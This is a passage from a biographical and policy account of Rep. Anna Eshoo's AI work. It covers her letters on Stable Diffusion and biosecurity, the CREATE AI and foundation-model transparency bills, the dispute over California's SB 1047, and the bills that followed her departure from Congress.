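The 2020 law provided none of this money. Establishing the NAIRR permanently required another act of Congress. Eshoo introduced a bill to do this, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023.

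### The Stable Diffusion letter

On August 22, 2022, while the task force was still working, a startup called Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public. It was a powerful AI model that produced pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 did the same, but it ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could refuse a request. Stable Diffusion was open-source as Eshoo used the term, meaning that anyone could download it, run it on their own machine and change it.

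A month later, Eshoo wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Alondra Nelson, who was leading the White House science office. In the letter, which Vote Smart reprints, she urged them to use any powers they had to deal with "unsafe releases" of this kind.

Some of the harms she listed had already happened. People had used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and posted them in chat rooms. Users of the message board 4chan were sharing pornography made with it, some of it showing real people. She also listed propaganda, disinformation and possible copyright violations. She inferred her most serious charge, that people had probably used the model to make sexual images of real children. She acknowledged that nobody could know how many illegal images existed, because people were making them privately on their own computers.

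Eshoo also blamed Stability AI's conduct. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had told users who wanted offensive images to "make it on your own GPUs", meaning the graphics chips in their own computers, once the model was out. Citing press reports, she suggested that the company had hurried the release to attract investors. In October it announced that it had raised $101 million (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 307*). The funding fits her suspicion, but a popular product would have attracted investors whatever the reason for its timing.

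She overstated one point when she wrote that Stability AI "took no discernable steps" to prevent misuse before the release. Later in the same letter, she described a tool in Stable Diffusion that tried to detect and block offensive images, and license terms that did not allow illegal content. Her real complaint was that these protections were weak. Because the code was public, a user could get around the filter, and the license relied on people choosing to obey it. A company that runs its own model can improve its filters when people find ways past them. *The coming AI ‘culture war’* (Law, 2023) reports that OpenAI said it had done this with DALL-E 2. Stability AI could not update the filters in copies that people had already downloaded.

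Eshoo then compared AI with nuclear technology, which can produce both electricity and "horrible atrocities". Both are dual-use, meaning they have beneficial and harmful uses. The government already limited the spread of some dual-use technical data through export controls, which can require a license to send sensitive goods or information abroad. She asked Sullivan and Nelson to investigate whether export controls could also limit the spread of unsafe AI models.

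The nuclear comparison is weak in two respects. The images she described were vile, but far less dangerous than nuclear weapons. And nuclear material is scarce and hard to make, while anyone can copy a model file in minutes. The ease of copying supports her view that safeguards have to come before release, but it also means that export controls could have done little about Stable Diffusion. Besides, Stability AI was based in London, and a university research team in Munich had published the first version.

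Eshoo also supported wider access to AI. In the same letter she called herself "an advocate for democratizing access to AI", praised Stability AI for sharing that goal and cited her research-cloud legislation. These positions are consistent if the important question is who controls access. The NAIRR task force later proposed that users log in and that the managing organization screen research projects for risks to privacy and civil rights, while Stability AI had no way to screen anyone. But her approach leaves out people with no connection to an approved institution or company, and many of Stable Diffusion's users were hobbyists.

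### Objections and the government's response

Ryan Khurana answered her in October 2022 in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company, so he had a business interest in the outcome. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish people who misuse a tool instead of restricting it in advance. Nobody holds Photoshop responsible for what people make with it, he wrote, and the First Amendment protects a lot of repugnant speech. He also warned that restrictions would leave a few large companies in control of AI.

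His principle works well when the police can find the person responsible. It works less well for images that people make at home and share anonymously, which worried Eshoo most. The free-speech argument doesn't cover sexual images of real children. His argument about the benefits was stronger. Within two months, developers had built many new products on Stability AI's technology, and some had recreated features of DALL-E 2 at much lower cost.

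Khurana also thought that the era in which "whoever owns the most compute wins at AI" was ending, which would have reduced the need for the NAIRR. Three months later, however, the task force concluded that the resource gap was "large and growing". Training a leading model from scratch was still expensive, even though running or adapting a finished one had become cheap.

Mostaque called the model "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression" in The New York Times' *Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022). In 2023 his company told the Senate that open models improve safety because outsiders can examine them. Larger companies have since argued for open models too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2026 that models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) can be downloaded are "essential to a healthy AI ecosystem", according to SecureWorld's *The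 AI Industry Just Picked a Side*.

There is no public record of Sullivan or Nelson replying directly to Eshoo, and Stable Diffusion stayed available. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, later addressed part of her concern when it recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use models need testing before developers release their weights.

The government eventually used export controls on AI models, though not on open-source ones. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the company kept on systems it controlled. This essentially forced the models offline, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Anthropic believed the department acted because Amazon had warned that users might be able to bypass Fable's safeguards against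 hacking. Eshoo had raised a similar problem with Stability AI's filter, but nothing suggests that officials were acting on her letter. Sam Liccardo, who succeeded her in the House, joined three colleagues of both parties in asking what legal authority and evidence the department had relied on. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) called the decision "a significant new application" of export-control powers.

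### AI and biosecurity

Eshoo wrote to the same two White House offices again on October 18, 2022, this time about biological and chemical threats. According to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*, she again cited Stable Diffusion as a model released without proper safeguards, and said the risks were "particularly acute" in biosecurity because people could easily redirect models built for drug discovery to design lethal molecules.

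This can happen because a drug-discovery model often has to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them. Someone who reverses that instruction can use the same knowledge to look for poisons. They would still have to make the substance and find a way to spread it, and some existing safeguards work at that stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, an industry group has a common procedure for checking both orders for genetic sequences and the customers who place them. That can help stop someone from building a dangerous virus, but not from making a toxic chemical.

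The subject was a natural one for Eshoo, who was chairing the Health Subcommittee when she sent the letter and had helped write the 2006 pandemic-preparedness law. That law dealt mainly with responding to an attack or outbreak. Now she wanted the government to act earlier, and to watch AI models as closely as "physical resources such as molecules or biologics." She made the link to pandemics more explicit in a later bill with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. In Vote Smart's *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, she warned that people could use AI to bring back some of history's worst pathogens.

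## AI bills, the dispute over SB 1047 and departure from Congress, 2023 to 2026

In her last term, Eshoo co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus with Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. The caucus is an informal group with no power to pass bills, but it was a good place to find cosponsors from both parties. Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act on July 28, 2023, with McCaul and the caucus's two vice chairs, Don Beyer of Virginia and Jay Obernolte of California.

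### The CREATE AI Act

Eshoo's 2020 bill had asked a task force to plan the NAIRR, the shared supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. The new bill would have made it a permanent program. A draft dated July 19, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), gave the National Science Foundation a year to set it up. An office at the foundation, with at least three full-time staff, would hold a competition to choose a nongovernmental organization to run the NAIRR. A group of federal agencies led by the director of the White House science office would approve the operating plan and request the budget.

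The NAIRR would offer computing time, some of it on commercial cloud services, along with datasets, training and "testbeds" where researchers could measure AI systems' performance. It would also provide access to existing AI models through a controlled interface. Researchers, teachers and students in the United States could use it if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency or another approved organization. Small businesses qualified only if they had received federal funding, so many of the venture-backed startups in Eshoo's district would not have qualified unless officials added a category for them. The draft also excluded anyone working for certain foreign governments, including China's and Russia's.

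Everyone eligible would get some free access and might have to pay for more. If researchers asked for more computing time than the NAIRR had, projects on safety, security, privacy and civil rights would get priority.

The draft left out the task force's cost estimate and specified no other amount. The NAIRR's resources would have depended on what Congress later chose to spend, so it could have been permanent but very small.

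The bill had 56 Democratic and 12 Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act*. The House Science Committee approved it on September 11, 2024, in a batch of nine AI bills. The National Science Foundation had started a two-year pilot of the NAIRR that January, Axios (2024) reported, so some researchers were already using a version of it. A Senate committee also approved the companion bill that year, but neither chamber held a floor vote before the Congress ended.

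### What AI developers would disclose

Beyer led the second bill, which he and Eshoo introduced on December 22, 2023. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Developers would send some information to the FTC and publish some on their own websites, and the FTC would collect the public information in one place.

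The FTC had to consider requiring developers to say where their training data came from, how they had filtered it, how much computing power they had used and what risks they foresaw. It also had to consider requiring test results, including how a model handled questions about medicine, elections, cybersecurity and making biological or chemical substances. The bill left the final list to the FTC. It did not require developers to make a model safer or hold one back.

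The rules would have applied to models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, which a popular chatbot would easily exceed. But the bill's definition of a foundation model was narrower than its stated purpose. Its findings focus on copyright lawsuits and on biased or inaccurate answers about health and lending. The definition covered only models that could perform well, perhaps after easy changes, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model that had copied thousands of artists' work might therefore have been exempt.

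The bill would also have required the FTC to consider different rules for open-source models, but it never got a committee vote. Beyer introduced another transparency bill in 2026, but no federal law requires these disclosures.

In July 2023 Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw introduced a bill that would have required federal health officials to assess whether AI could help someone create dangerous pathogens. In March 2024 she and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which would have required developers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio so that online platforms could label them.

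### Retirement and the House AI Task Force

Eshoo announced on November 21, 2023, that she would not run for a seventeenth term. By her count, presidents had signed 66 of her bills into law. That figure, like her later total of 68, must include text that passed inside other members' bills, so it can't be compared with a list of laws that carry her name.

During her last year in Congress, she served on the House AI Task Force, a temporary group of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans. Obernolte led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The group met dozens of AI experts and published its recommendations in December 2024, but it could not pass or amend bills. Eshoo's most contested action on AI that year concerned a bill in the California legislature, where she had no vote.

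### SB 1047 and the two letters

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or shut down the power grid, and take reasonable care to prevent it. They would also have had to publish their safety plans and be able to shut down any copy of the model in their possession. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster with much the same purpose as the NAIRR.

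On August 15, 2024, eight House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names Zoe Lofgren of San Jose as their leader. Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed the letter. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill.

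That same day an Assembly committee approved the bill with amendments, several of them suggested by the AI company Anthropic. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that Wiener had dropped a planned agency and the threat of perjury charges against developers who wrongly certified a model as safe. He had also allowed the attorney general to sue only after a harm or when one was imminent. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the changes had improved the bill but the legislature should still reject it.

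Two replies address most of the same points. Wiener's (2024) *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* answered an earlier letter from Lofgren that Eshoo had not signed, though its main points were similar. *Setting the Record Straight*, by Encode Justice vice president Gandhi, addressed Eshoo and the other signers by name. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, was one of the bill's official sponsors.

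### Safety tests and open models

Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Researchers disagreed about basic definitions, and the tests and standards that companies would need to follow the law were badly underdeveloped. Lofgren and Eshoo thought this left too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law.

Wiener replied that the largest developers had already promised the White House to run safety tests, and that the federal standards agency, NIST, had just published draft guidance on dangerous misuse. He wrote that lawmakers would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear. Gandhi added that the bill required only "reasonable care" and did not make NIST's guidance compulsory.

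The "reasonable care" standard can become stricter as tests improve, which partly answers the objection. But a company might not find out what was reasonable until the state sued it. Poor tests are also an odd reason to relax, since they make it harder to know that a model is safe.

The letters' other technical argument was about open-source models. Lofgren and Eshoo feared the bill would push developers to keep their best models closed. They considered openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" and thought small firms would find it harder to compete with the largest AI companies without it. The August 15 signers also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with their products.

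Wiener had already made some concessions here. A developer did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, and anyone else who spent more than $10 million adapting a model became responsible for its safety. But removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than that, so the original developer could still have been liable for a cheap and dangerous modification. This was the letters' best argument, and Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made a similar complaint to Roll Call. A company that found its model could help make a weapon would have struggled to show that releasing it for download was reasonable, though Wiener's supporters could fairly answer that such a model should not be released that way.

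Eshoo's position was popular with companies in and around her district. Meta and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had raised similar concerns, and Gandhi accused the signers of echoing industry talking points. But some opposition to the bill came from universities, including Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, who had helped originate the idea of the NAIRR.

### Which harms, and which government

The eight Democrats complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring disinformation and sexual deepfakes, which were already hurting people. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted to stop biological and chemical weapons through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They also pointed out that Californians could still download a modified model released in another state.

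Wiener answered that California usually passes bills one at a time, and he listed nine others on subjects such as deepfakes and election ads. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, by one lawyer's count in Roll Call, so the complaint that SB 1047 ignored current harms was weak. The point about downloads was stronger, although the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models. The risks have also become harder to call hypothetical since fears of hacking apparently led to the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

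Finally, Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the federal government should handle these risks, because AI crosses state borders and only Washington can negotiate with other countries. They noted that they had often defended California's laws from Congress, but they thought AI safety was different. Eshoo had voted against a national privacy bill in 2022 to protect those laws.

Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data." Gandhi noted that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed a better one. The argument for waiting depended on Congress acting, which it still hasn't done. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

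### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill ignored whether a company was using its model for something risky. He agreed with Lofgren and Eshoo that regulation needed better evidence. But he rejected their view that it should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Google, Mozilla and many investors also opposed the bill, so it's hard to say how much the two letters mattered.

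Lofgren and Eshoo had supported three parts of SB 1047: its whistleblower protections, the public reporting added in August, and CalCompute, though they weren't sure how the state would pay for CalCompute. Eshoo had about three months left in office when the bill was vetoed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then urged the California members who had opposed the bill to pass whistleblower protections in Congress, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

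All three parts returned in Wiener's later bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. For CalCompute, it only has a group of experts draw up a plan. It leaves out SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes and its shutdown requirement. Newsom (2025), in *SB 53 Signing Message*, said the law would help California "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents". SB 53 is fairly close to what Eshoo had said she could support and to the transparency bill she had introduced with Beyer. However, she had left Congress by then, and there is no evidence that she influenced it.

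### Had she changed her mind about open models?

In September 2022, Eshoo asked the White House whether export controls could limit unsafe open-source releases like Stable Diffusion. Less than two years later, she opposed SB 1047 partly because it might discourage open-source releases.

These positions can be reconciled, because she wanted the federal government to act in both cases. Her complaint about Stable Diffusion concerned images that people were already making, and sexual images made without consent were one of the "demonstratable" harms that she and Lofgren wanted lawmakers to address in 2024. SB 1047 would have done nothing about such images, and it would not have covered Stable Diffusion because the model cost far less than $100 million to train.

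Her position on biosecurity is harder to explain. Her October 2022 letter had asked officials to watch AI models as closely as physical materials. In August 2024 she and Lofgren wrote that the country should focus on the physical tools, and described the misuse that SB 1047 targeted as "speculative". They also argued that a model released elsewhere would reach California anyway. The same argument applies to export controls, since Americans can download a model that a foreign company releases.

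She may have concluded that the tests weren't good enough to support a law, or she may have deferred to Lofgren's committee staff, whose advice the August 19 letter cites at length. The letter doesn't mention her earlier requests. Her record is reasonably consistent on deepfakes and on which government should act, but she seems to have become less willing to restrict the models themselves when it comes to biological weapons.

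### Her successor and her unfinished bills

Sam Liccardo, a former mayor of San Jose, won Eshoo's seat in November 2024. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party. In the March primary, two other Democrats, Evan Low and Joe Simitian, tied for second place with 30,249 votes each. A recount put Low ahead by five votes, and Liccardo then beat him comfortably. Liccardo took office on January 3, 2025.

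Obernolte reintroduced the CREATE AI Act that March, with Beyer as the first Democrat on the bill. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* lists 26 Democratic sponsors, including Liccardo, and nine Republicans. A Senate companion followed on April 29, 2026, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026*. On June 25 the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0. LegiScan's history showed no floor vote as of early September. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

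They have at least one other route, because Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a section on the NAIRR in their draft of a much larger bill, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Congress created the NAIRR task force as part of a larger bill in 2020, but the more disputed parts of this one could delay the program. In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

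On June 25 the committee also approved, by 35 to 0, a new Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act sponsored by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. It has the same title as Eshoo's labeling bill but requires less of companies. It directs NIST to support research and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Lofgren offered and then withdrew an amendment for a pilot program on standards for telling users about such content. Another bill approved that day, the READ AI Models Act, would have NIST develop voluntary templates for developers to document their models, whereas Eshoo and Beyer had wanted the FTC to make disclosure compulsory.
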